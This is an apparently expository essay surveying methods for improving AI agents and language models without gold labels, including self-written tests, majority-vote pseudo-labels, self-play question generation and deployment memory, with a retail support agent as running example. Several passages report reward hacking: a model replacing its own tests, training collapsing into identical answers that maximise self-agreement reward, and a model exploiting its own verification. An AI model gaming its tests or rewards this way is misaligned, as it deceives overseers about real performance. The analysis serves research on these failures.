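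The mechanical sandbox checks evidently carry information about quality. Across 4,059 test runs, those that passed the checks averaged 73.9% under official grading, while those that failed averaged 46.0%. The checks were needed alongside the language model, which on its own passed 12 of 54 runs in which the execution had broken. In the memory benchmark, the reviewer ranked 82% of pairs of instruction files in the same order as the official scores.

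Benchmark tasks also suit this method better than many customer messages would. When a task names the calendar, the guests and the required format, the model can take most of the checklist from the task itself. For a message like "where's my stuff?", it would have to get most of the requirements from the retailer's policy or guess them.

### Tests taken from the incumbent

When a change is not supposed to affect behaviour, the existing version can supply the expected results. For instance, the retailer's nightly process might rewrite the script that reads order numbers so that it runs faster. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generate tests for this situation from the old code before anyone modifies it.

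The TeSearch system asks a language model for many sets of tests. It scores each set by multiplying the share of the code's lines that the tests run by the share of small planted faults, called mutants, that make at least one test fail. If several sets tie for the highest score, TeSearch returns the smallest, because the loop has to run the tests on every edit.

The researchers tried these tests on eight modules of mini-swe-agent, a small open coding agent. GPT-5.4 wrote 64 revisions of each module, some meant to preserve its behaviour and some meant to change it. Two people checked the revisions and kept 470, of which 217 changed the behaviour and 253 did not. The gate rejected a revision if any test that used to pass now failed.

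The generated tests caught 59.9% of the behaviour-changing revisions, compared with 25.3% for the tests that came with the code. They wrongly rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions (4.0%), while the existing tests rejected none. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no call to a language model. Detection ranged from 41% to 95% across modules. Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the overall improvement is that ordinary tests check whether a module does its job, while tests built to catch planted faults also check details such as separators and default values.

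These tests still missed 87 of the 217 changes. More importantly, they check whether behaviour stayed the same, not whether it improved. If the old script drops the leading zero from an order number, the tests will record the shortened number as correct, and the gate will reject the repair. The gate would also reject a new rule about confirming cancellations, because the rule changes behaviour on purpose. The retailer could use such a gate for edits that only tidy or speed up its code, but would first have to identify them.

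### Tests taken from a complaint

A bug report offers the opposite kind of test, one that the incumbent should fail. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses such tests in SEA, a system for agents that repair software. A model reads the bug description, and sometimes the source code, and writes short scripts that should succeed once the bug is fixed. SEA keeps a script only if it fails on the unrepaired code for a reason other than its own syntax errors, and a judge checks that the failure matches the reported symptom.

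SEA then scores a proposed repair by the share of these scripts that change from failing to passing. It can set the score to zero if the repair breaks something that used to work. The benchmark's official tests grade only the finished repair. Sengupta argues that reproducing a bug is easier than fixing it, because the bug report already describes what goes wrong.

A retailer could treat complaints the same way. If a customer reports that the agent cancelled order 1128 when she had asked about order 1182, a test could replay her request and check which order gets cancelled. The agent should fail this test under its current instructions. The complaint gives the loop outside evidence, because the customer noticed an error that the agent's log had recorded as a success.

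The reported results can't show how much the self-written tests helped. Sengupta ran each configuration once on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-5.5 solved 29 tasks in a control that had the same surrounding software but none of SEA's methods. It solved 32 with the self-written tests alone and 34 with the full system. With GLM 5.2, the full system raised the count from 24 to 28. But another GPT-5.5 configuration solved 36 tasks even though its gate accepted no edits, so it was effectively a second run of the control. Two runs of the same agent therefore differed by seven tasks, more than any of the claimed gains.

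In the event logs, the agent did run tests about 50% more often than in the control, and it debugged for longer. However, the scripts only chose between repairs to a single bug, and the full system ran with its gate for harness edits switched off to save time. SEA is therefore an example of how to write a useful test in advance, but it provides little evidence about whether such tests can select lasting changes.

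A bad repair can still pass a script that fails on the old version. If the test for the complaint checks only that order 1182 ends up cancelled, an instruction to cancel all of a customer's open orders would pass. Sengupta accepts that such false passes happen and describes a passing repair as "promising" until the official tests have graded it.

### What writing the test first can fix

Even without labels, setting a test before the candidate exists has two benefits. It prevents one failure seen in the Atari experiments, where a model could replace its tests in the same step as the policy. It also holds both versions to the same requirements, so any difference in their scores comes from their work or from the grading.

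A fixed test can still miss the same things the agent misses, as a judge can. If the model writing the cancellation checklist doesn't know the warehouse's rule about packed parcels, writing the checklist a day earlier wouldn't help, because the rule isn't in the customer's message or the tool descriptions. A complaint after a parcel arrives could reveal the rule, and the retailer could then turn that complaint into a test.

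With repeated use, edits can also adapt to the checklist, as they can to a judge, because GUARD's proposer receives the list of failed requirements. Sandbox checks are harder to exploit because they examine the database rather than the wording, but they cover only part of the checklist.

How much these gaps matter depends on the quality of the edits the gate receives. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes ELITE, a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own source code with very basic checks and keeps changes without using any task score. ELITE develops several changes separately from the same parent version, and fixed scripts confirm that each one compiles, loads and keeps the required interfaces. A language model then reads the changes that pass and combines the compatible ones into a new version, which must also pass short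 trials of its main functions.

ELITE raised the agent's success rate on 60 software tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that chose their versions by task scores, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 86.7% and 88.3%. ELITE's performance collapsed without its validity checks. But those checks could only establish that the new agent worked at all, so the improvement had to come from the proposed changes and the model's reading of the code.

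Writing its own tests may work better for a coding agent, whose faults a capable model can often see in the source, than for a customer-support agent, whose correct rules are partly unwritten. An instruction that gives customers the wrong refund deadline would load without an error and pass every similarly basic check.

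## Can a model's agreement with itself replace labels?

A self-written test covers only the rules its author knows. Another approach, which needs no rules, is to run the model many times on the same task and see whether it keeps giving the same answer. If the support agent handles one refund request fifteen times and refuses eleven times, the retailer could treat refusal as correct without anyone checking. Researchers have mostly used this idea to train a model's weights on questions that come without answers.

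### What a vote can correct

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample from the model is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of 15 samples is right when at least 8 of them are, which has probability

Σ C(15, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 15.

The majority is right about 79% of the time if p is 0.6, but only about 21% of the time if p is 0.4. With 101 samples, these figures become about 98% and 2%, so adding samples helps when p is 0.6 and hurts when p is 0.4.

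Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate chance variation due to limited sampling from the bias that remains when the model's most common answer is wrong. They note that a system generally can't detect this bias without outside supervision.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any other. It can win with 20% of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered.

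### Training on the vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 responses to each question and takes the most common final answer, y*, as a "pseudo-label". Each response y then earns the reward

R(y, y*) = 1 if its final answer is y*, and 0 otherwise.

The training step changes the weights θ in the direction that raises the expected reward,

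θ ← θ + η ∇θ E[R(y, y*)],

where η sets the size of the step. In practice the algorithm compares each response with the average for the same question. If 60% of the responses agree with the pseudo-label, those responses score 1 against an average of 0.6 and become more likely. The other 40% score 0 and become less likely. This happens whether or not the pseudo-label is right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a later study by a team that overlaps with TTRL's, work out where this leads. Let p now be the majority answer's share of the model's responses, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training against one fixed vote ran to its end, the new share p* would satisfy

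p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

With β at 1, a share of 60% would rise to 80%, and then to 92% in a second round. Real training moves the share only part of the way at each step. He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share. A share that always rises could still level off below 100%, but in their runs on a small set of problems it did approach 100%.

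The gain in accuracy from sharpening depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one in 60% of its samples on 70 questions and 40% on another 30. Its average accuracy is 54%. Complete sharpening would raise this to 70%, but the model would then answer the other 30 questions wrongly every time. It would also remove the disagreement between samples that might have helped someone spot these errors.

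### Rewarding confidence

A system can also reward the model for confidence in its tokens, without a vote. A response consists of n tokens (short pieces of text), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy, H, measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities, so it is low when one token gets nearly all of the probability. In the table, πₜ is the model's distribution at position t, πₜ(yₜ) is the probability of the chosen token, and KL(U‖πₜ) measures how far the distribution is from an even spread, U. The last column lists the failures that He and colleagues observed.

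| Reward | Formula | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Average of KL(U‖πₜ) | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Average of −H(πₜ) | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average of log πₜ(yₜ) | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of all πₜ(yₜ) | Very short answers |

None of the formulas includes the correct answer. The last one favours short responses because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response has a probability of about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem, but a model can raise the average by repeating a phrase to which it assigns high probability.

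### TTRL's gains

Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL separately to each benchmark's unlabelled questions, then tested the model on the same questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice science questions. The scores are average accuracy for a single response before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
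|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and models trained on one benchmark also improved on others. On MATH-500, the 7B model improved nearly as much as it did when trained on the test questions with their correct answers.

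Better mathematics probably doesn't explain all of the 1.5B model's improvement. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't explain all of its early failures. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and it may often have run out of space before stating an answer. After training, those responses averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on the easiest problems rose to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, where format should matter less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

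Zuo and colleagues also claim that TTRL can improve a model beyond its starting majority vote, which might seem to be the limit for a model trained on its own votes. On AMC, the trained 1.5B model's single responses scored, on average, more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote over 16 responses. They attribute this to taking new votes at each step, since a better model produces better pseudo-labels.

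This doesn't contradict the sharpening result, which treats each question in isolation. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right, so training on one question can evidently change which answer wins on another.

The size of the advantage over plain voting is less certain. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in nearly the same way. They compared votes over 32 responses before and after training and describe the gain as relatively limited. Voting over 32 responses per question could therefore give much of the benefit without training.

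### Rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, the 7B model's initial pseudo-labels were right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". If the correct answer is 12, the pseudo-label is 15 and a response says 20, the response earns 0, the same reward the correct label would give. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that few matched a wrong label, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

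The 92% is only about five points higher than the accuracy of a rule that gives every response 0. For a model that solves 12.9% of the problems, that rule would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is also wrong. Wrong responses are more likely to match a wrong pseudo-label on multiple-choice questions because there are few wrong options, which may be one reason the GPQA gains were small.

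### Collapse under longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model's peak performance matched that of a model trained with gold labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it at first improved about as fast as the gold-label version and reached about 75% of that version's final performance. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the gold-label version kept improving slowly.

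The model's reward rose sharply during the collapse. Its responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. These final answers agree perfectly, so the responses earn the highest possible reward. This failure goes further than sharpening, because the model gets even questions it used to answer correctly wrong.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with all five rewards in the table. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned settings such as the batch size and the number of samples. Even with the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

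They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model grew more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Whether the model collapsed depended on the amount of data. After 600 training steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems had not collapsed, while those trained on 512 or more had. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon agrees with itself on every question, which leaves no training signal. A larger set keeps supplying new questions, so the model gains more from a shortcut that works on all of them. TTRL trains on small benchmarks, which helps to explain why it looked stable.

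In a more extreme test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but scores on AIME and AMC still rose. The model can't have learned the correct benchmark answers from labels that were nearly all wrong, so a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that the pseudo-labels are correct.

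Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B further trained on reasoning remained stable. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a label-free way to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. This measure saves computation but still needs labels, because they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy compares the model's rewards with gold rewards.

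### Delaying the collapse

The most direct remedy Shafayat and colleagues tested was early stopping. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with its gold labels and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. This preserved nearly all of the gain, but it required gold labels to decide when to stop.

Two of their other remedies needed no labels. One used fixed pseudo-labels from the starting model, so the model being trained could no longer increase its reward by changing the target. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The other trained only on the third of the problems where the starting model's answers were most consistent. This delayed collapse and performed nearly as well as gold-label training on the full set. Both remedies still rely on the starting model's majority answers, so they make training safer but don't identify which of those answers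 are wrong.

Later methods mostly restrict or supplement the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a positive label only when agreement is strong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a second view of the data and separates the reward from the model being trained. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with tools, so the most common answer can lose if it is wrong. Of these three, only the last uses evidence from outside the models. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), pseudo-label accuracy rose steadily over three iterations, but that method also trains on some labelled examples.

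A model's explicit check of its own work can be more useful than its confidence. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Each model judged whether its own expression reached the target, which is much easier than finding the expression. These verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising.

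### Training on invented questions

TTRL still needs someone to supply questions. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, has a model invent programming tasks and then solve them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as self-play on code, checked by running Python. For example, if the task is to predict what a program prints, running the program gives the answer with very little compute. Absolute Zero needs no human labels, but a trusted executable check counts as a gold label, so its training is not reference-free.

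Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the executor as well. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the majority, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the system keeps those on which 3 to 7 of the Solver's ten answers match. The Solver trains on these with the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and the cycle repeats.

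Huang and colleagues compared the two systems on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero for every model, though it trained on mathematics while Absolute Zero trained on code. These scores were measured after 45 training steps. R-Zero's gains did not last in a longer run, where the 4B model's score rose to 49.1 at step 45 and fell to 46.5 at step 60. Smaller models peaked earlier.

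### How R-Zero's labels got worse

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced much of this decline to the questions. They ran R-Zero for five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid questions had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions.

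These figures set a rough upper limit on the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, since a question with no right answer can't have a right label. The limit was even lower for the fifth round's training data. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid, so at least 72% of the labels could not have been correct.

Huang and colleagues expected the filter to improve quality, because very low agreement often signals a badly posed question. But the filter also discards questions on which the Solver agrees with itself strongly, many of which are clear. A contradictory question can easily split the Solver's answers and land in the middle range of agreement, where the Challenger earns its highest reward. Training therefore encourages more such questions.

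To test whether invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid. They trained another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The average score was 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired one. The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it treated reworded versions of the most common type as 22 separate groups.

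Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to reject invalid questions, then rewards the Challenger only for questions that seem valid and new. After ten rounds, R-Quest's model was 5.8 points above its starting score and R-Zero's was 11.6 points below. R-Quest still relies on labels, but most of the labelling happens at the start. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, supplied the validity labels and reference answers for the first stage. R-Quest doesn't call that model again once the loop begins, but a tenth of each later round's training repeats the first-stage material.

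Labels also influence the published comparison. In their main results, Li and colleagues report each method's score at its best round, which they identified from benchmark scores. A user without labels wouldn't know to stop R-Zero after round three, when its score peaked.

### Agreement as a gate

All of these methods change the model's weights. The retailer's model is fixed, but its nightly gate could still use agreement. The gate would run the candidate and the incumbent ten times each on every test conversation and compare the final states of the order database. It would accept the candidate if the candidate's runs ended in the same state more often than the incumbent's.

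Suppose the retailer allows refunds for 30 days, and a customer asks for one on day 40. The incumbent's instructions don't mention the deadline, so the agent sometimes guesses wrong.

| Deadline in the instructions | Runs that refuse the refund | Agreement | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (incumbent) | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 30 days (true) | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 days (false) | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% |

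The gate would accept either instruction, because the true and false deadlines produce identical agreement on this conversation and no threshold could separate them. A judge may have information that the agent lacks, but here the only evidence is the agent's own consistency. An instruction to refuse every refund would produce even higher agreement across the whole batch, much as Shafayat and colleagues' model earned full reward by giving the same answer to everything. If the agent also saved its most common answers as memories, the mistake would spread to those too.

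The retailer could instead freeze the incumbent's majority outcomes and require the candidate to match them, as Shafayat and colleagues did with the original model's labels. This gate would reject the false deadline in the example. It would protect the agent wherever the incumbent is usually right, but it would also block corrections to mistakes the incumbent usually makes.

Agreement could still help the retailer decide where to spend its labelling budget. If the runs split six to four on a refund request, the experienced employee could look at that conversation first and find that the instructions lack a deadline. This works only while the runs disagree. Once the false 60-day rule is in place, every run grants the refund, so the conversation is no longer picked out for the employee to check.

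## What can a deployed agent learn from the tasks it meets?

The retailer can't learn whether its refund deadline is 30 days or 60 by running one conversation ten times, but it might learn this from the following week's work. The payment system may block a late refund, a customer may complain, or an accountant may reverse the transaction. Live tasks vary widely in how much they reveal. In the least informative case, the agent attempts each task once and receives no response.

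### One attempt and no feedback

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, studied this case for agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Such an agent can't practise on a real account, because an email it has sent stays sent. The researchers therefore set three conditions:

- no ground truth, meaning no labels, rewards, demonstrations or human feedback for any task
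- one attempt at each task when it arrives, with no retries, extra samples or resets
- no learning outside deployment, so no training phase or practice beforehand

The agent may still learn from anything that automated models can work out from its past attempts.

The three streams of tasks come from existing benchmarks. The WebArena stream has 108 tasks on four websites, the VisualWebArena stream has 137 on three, and the MobileWorld stream has 40 on an Android phone. The agent goes through each stream in three rounds, with the tasks in a different order each time. The websites reset between rounds and the phone resets before every task, so the agent can't pass a task because of work it did earlier.

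The benchmark's checker scores each attempt as it happens, and the result is the average score over the whole stream. Neither the agent nor the models that help it learn receive these scores. The baseline is the same agent with frozen weights, run on the same tasks in the same order.

This protocol is close to a loop that uses gold labels only to measure performance, since the run ends when the tasks run out and the agent always uses its latest version.

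### How SOLO updates the agent

The SOLO method changes a set of added weights about 0.2% the size of the model. After each attempt, it goes through four steps.

1. A judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the instruction, the screens and the actions, and decides whether the agent completed the task.
2. If the judge approves the attempt, it joins a window holding the four most recently admitted examples.
3. If the judge rejects it, another model looks for an early part of the attempt that completed a smaller task. A verifier checks this claim against the screen that followed. If it agrees, that part joins the window with the smaller task as its instruction.
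4. Each new example triggers one small training step on the window, as long as the window contains at least one attempt that the judge approved whole.

For example, an agent that fails to cancel order 1182 may still have found the right page. SOLO could keep the first few clicks as a successful attempt at "open order 1182".

The training step doesn't treat the agent's actions as correct answers. At each position in its responses, the model gives every possible next token a probability p. SOLO takes the four most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the target

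q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p over the top four tokens).

It then lowers the loss −Σ q(v) log p(v). If the top four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the targets are about 0.67, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.02. Training moves a little probability from unlikely tokens to the likely ones without changing their order. It changes almost nothing where the model is already nearly certain.

The table compares SOLO with the frozen agent and two methods that store experience in memory. AWM saves workflows from attempts that a judge approved, while DMS keeps and prunes records of subtasks. Both used the same judge as SOLO. Each figure is the average success rate over three runs.

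| Stream | Agent | Frozen | AWM | DMS | SOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | UI-TARS-7B | 20.8% | 22.7% | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| WebArena | Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.1% | 18.7% | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| VisualWebArena | UI-TARS-7B | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.8% | 14.7% | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| MobileWorld | UI-TARS-7B | 6.1% | 9.7% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| MobileWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.7% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 13.3% |

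Without using labels, SOLO improved the success rate by 3 to 6 points in every row. The gains were modest, and the agents were weak. With Qwen on VisualWebArena, SOLO completed about 24 of the 137 tasks in the first round and 32 in the third, while the frozen agent stayed near 20.

Scores were higher with GPT-5-mini than with the three models the researchers tried in its place, so the table may slightly overstate the method's gains. With those three models, including the agent's own, Qwen still gained 2.5 to 4.3 points on the two web streams. The researchers also tested only one task order per stream.

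### Learning from a judge that is often wrong

The judge made many mistakes. With Qwen, only 51% of the attempts it approved on VisualWebArena had succeeded, and 66% on WebArena. When the researchers replaced it with the benchmark's own checker, which is always right, the success rate did not improve. On VisualWebArena it was 20.5% with the checker and 20.9% with the judge, and on WebArena it was 23.4% with the checker and 24.9% with the judge.

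Errors like these would do much more harm in a gate. SOLO tolerates them, plausibly because a wrong verdict only adds an unsuitable example to the window, and the training target is still the model's own set of likely tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge acts as a loose filter, admitting attempts that at least look like completed tasks.

Another experiment trained the model without a judge, by making it more confident after every attempt. On VisualWebArena, successes fell from about 20 in the first round to between 1 and 8 in the third, as the agent increasingly ended tasks at the first step. On WebArena, the success rate did not change. The drop on VisualWebArena resembles the collapse seen in mathematics when models are trained on their own confidence. But the experiment also changed the training target, so it can't show how much of SOLO's gain came from the judge.

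It was clearer that partial successes helped. Without the smaller tasks from failed attempts, SOLO's average gain on the two web streams fell by about two-thirds.

SOLO has no gate, so it never compares the new weights with the old ones. With Qwen on WebArena, the average attempt grew from 9.4 steps in the first round to 11.9 in the third, and the share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 7% to 19%. In a variant that trained the model to copy its exact past actions, that share reached 74%, and the success rate fell back to the frozen agent's level.

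The retailer could monitor the length of its conversations without labels, but length alone wouldn't show whether the agent was getting worse, since the full version of SOLO was still improving as its attempts got longer. Setting the added weights to zero restores the original agent exactly. The researchers did not test a way to decide when to do this, and three rounds are weak evidence about a year of deployment.

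### Mixed streams

The agents in these experiments met the same tasks three times within one benchmark. Saved experience can become harmful when the stream of tasks is more varied. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found this with five methods that store lessons, memories or skills as text without changing the model's weights.

The agents worked through 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including software repair, document research and telephone-company support. They learned without labels, from the results of their actions and their own reviews of each attempt. In the "isolated" arrangement, the agent kept a separate memory for each benchmark. In the "sequential" arrangement, it carried one memory from each benchmark to the next. In the "interleaved" arrangement, it used one memory for all 300 tasks in a shuffled order.

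| Arrangement | Configurations above the unchanged agent | Configurations below it | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 34 of 45 | 11 of 45 | +1.37 |
| Sequential | 28 of 45 | 16 of 45 | +0.75 |
| Interleaved | 28 of 45 | 17 of 45 | +0.90 |

In about a third of all configurations, the updated agent did worse than the unchanged agent. Averaged over the five methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.0 to 2.7 points and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.9 to 1.8, but GPT-5.4 lost 0.4 to 0.8.

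Yan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model fails too often to collect useful experience. This is possible, but three models are too few to establish it. GPT-5.4 also scored 2% on a set of expert questions where Gemini scored 52%, so its low average may reflect something particular to the setup. The researchers caution that their ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere.

Chance also had a large effect. With one memory method, GPT-5.4 averaged 50% on the support tasks, with a standard deviation of 36 points across three task orders. Average changes of one or two points are small by comparison.

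How an agent stores its lessons may matter on a mixed stream. ACE, which puts all its lessons in one document, gained 2.3 points in the isolated arrangement and lost 1.3 in the interleaved one. ReasoningBank, which retrieves only the lessons that seem relevant to the current task, gained 0.8 points in the isolated arrangement and 1.8 in the interleaved one. At the support desk, a growing page of delivery lessons could hinder the agent when the next customer asks about a refund.

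No method was best for every model. The memory method A-Mem had the highest average with GPT-5.4 and the lowest with Gemini. Yan and colleagues therefore advise choosing the method separately for each model. The retailer would need labelled tasks to make that choice, even if the chosen method then ran without them.

### Checking a lesson before storing it

One way to keep bad lessons out of memory is to attempt the task again and compare the attempts. *RefCon* (Prathama, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and uses no gold labels at any stage. An agent makes three attempts at each task, each time trying to improve on the previous one. The model then looks for differences that seem to explain why some steps worked and others failed. It writes lessons from these differences, and the system stores those that don't repeat existing ones.

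A GLM-4.6 agent without memory completed 63.8% of AppWorld tasks. ACE and ReasoningBank, learning from a single unlabelled attempt, lowered the rate to 59.6% and 56.1% respectively. RefCon raised the rate to 74.3%, and ACE with gold labels reached 78.0%. ACE had improved AppWorld scores without labels in its own paper, so learning from one attempt evidently helps some agents and harms others.

RefCon's 74.3% is its score on the third attempt, so part of the gain comes from retrying. A test on a small set of software repairs better separates the effect of retrying from that of stored lessons. RefCon solved 57.3% on its first attempt, compared with 50.7% for the agent without memory, so stored lessons seem to have helped even before any retry. By the third attempt, RefCon had reached 60.0%, while an agent that only refined its answers had reached 54.0%.

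Retrying can also spoil a good answer. On a tool-calling benchmark, RefCon scored 63.3%, slightly below the 65.3% scored by a method that compared independent attempts. Prathama and colleagues attribute the gap to refinements that damaged correct work.

The support agent can't handle a real cancellation three times, so it doesn't meet SOLO's condition of one attempt. But that night, the retailer could replay the request with a simulated customer and a copy of the database, and compare the attempts. The quality of the lesson would then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

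### Verdicts and corrections

In some deployments, the agent gets feedback on how a task turned out. A reviewer may approve its work, or a supervisor may correct it the next morning. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent with fixed weights could learn from such feedback. They work for The Memory Company and were testing its memory system, Spark.

The test used 97 banking tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The researchers compared three conditions.

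- The baseline agent searches the documents but remembers nothing between conversations.
- The second agent learns after each conversation whether it succeeded.
- The third agent learns this too, and after a failure it also receives the correct sequence of actions.

After every conversation, an agent with memory writes a rule stating what to do in a given situation. If the agent knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but may not guess the right action. The system blocks new memories during a conversation so the agent can't save a confident mistake before it learns whether it succeeded.

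Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing each pass before starting the next. The table gives the average success rate over the four passes. The researchers did not test Claude Sonnet 5 with verdicts alone because of the cost.

| Model | No memory | Verdicts | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | – | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate 1.6-fold and corrections 2.6-fold. For Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised it 1.6-fold. Mistral gained 10.6 points with corrections (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7), so the gain is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks, although the team ran each condition only once.

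Corrections helped most where the agent lacked a fact it couldn't discover by trying again. Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and 5 with verdicts alone. But after solving a task, it was less likely to solve it again on the next pass with corrections (65%) than with verdicts alone (88%).

On the first pass through the tasks, the agent's success rate was close to the baseline's, even though its memory already held lessons from earlier tasks. Tablan and colleagues take this as a sign that each task depended on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows that the agent learned to handle situations that recur in slightly different conversations, but improved little on new ones. This kind of learning could still greatly benefit a retailer whose customers keep asking the same questions.

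One model can also use the memory that another has built. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it used the rules Sonnet had collected, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it used the rules Mistral had collected. A retailer that switched models might therefore be able to keep what the old one had learned.

### Is feedback a gold label?

In this experiment, the benchmark produced feedback by comparing the database with a recorded correct state, and it reported the result without error. A correction gave more information because it contained the right actions. The proposer used these labels to write new rules, so the agent was learning from deployment feedback but was not reference-free.

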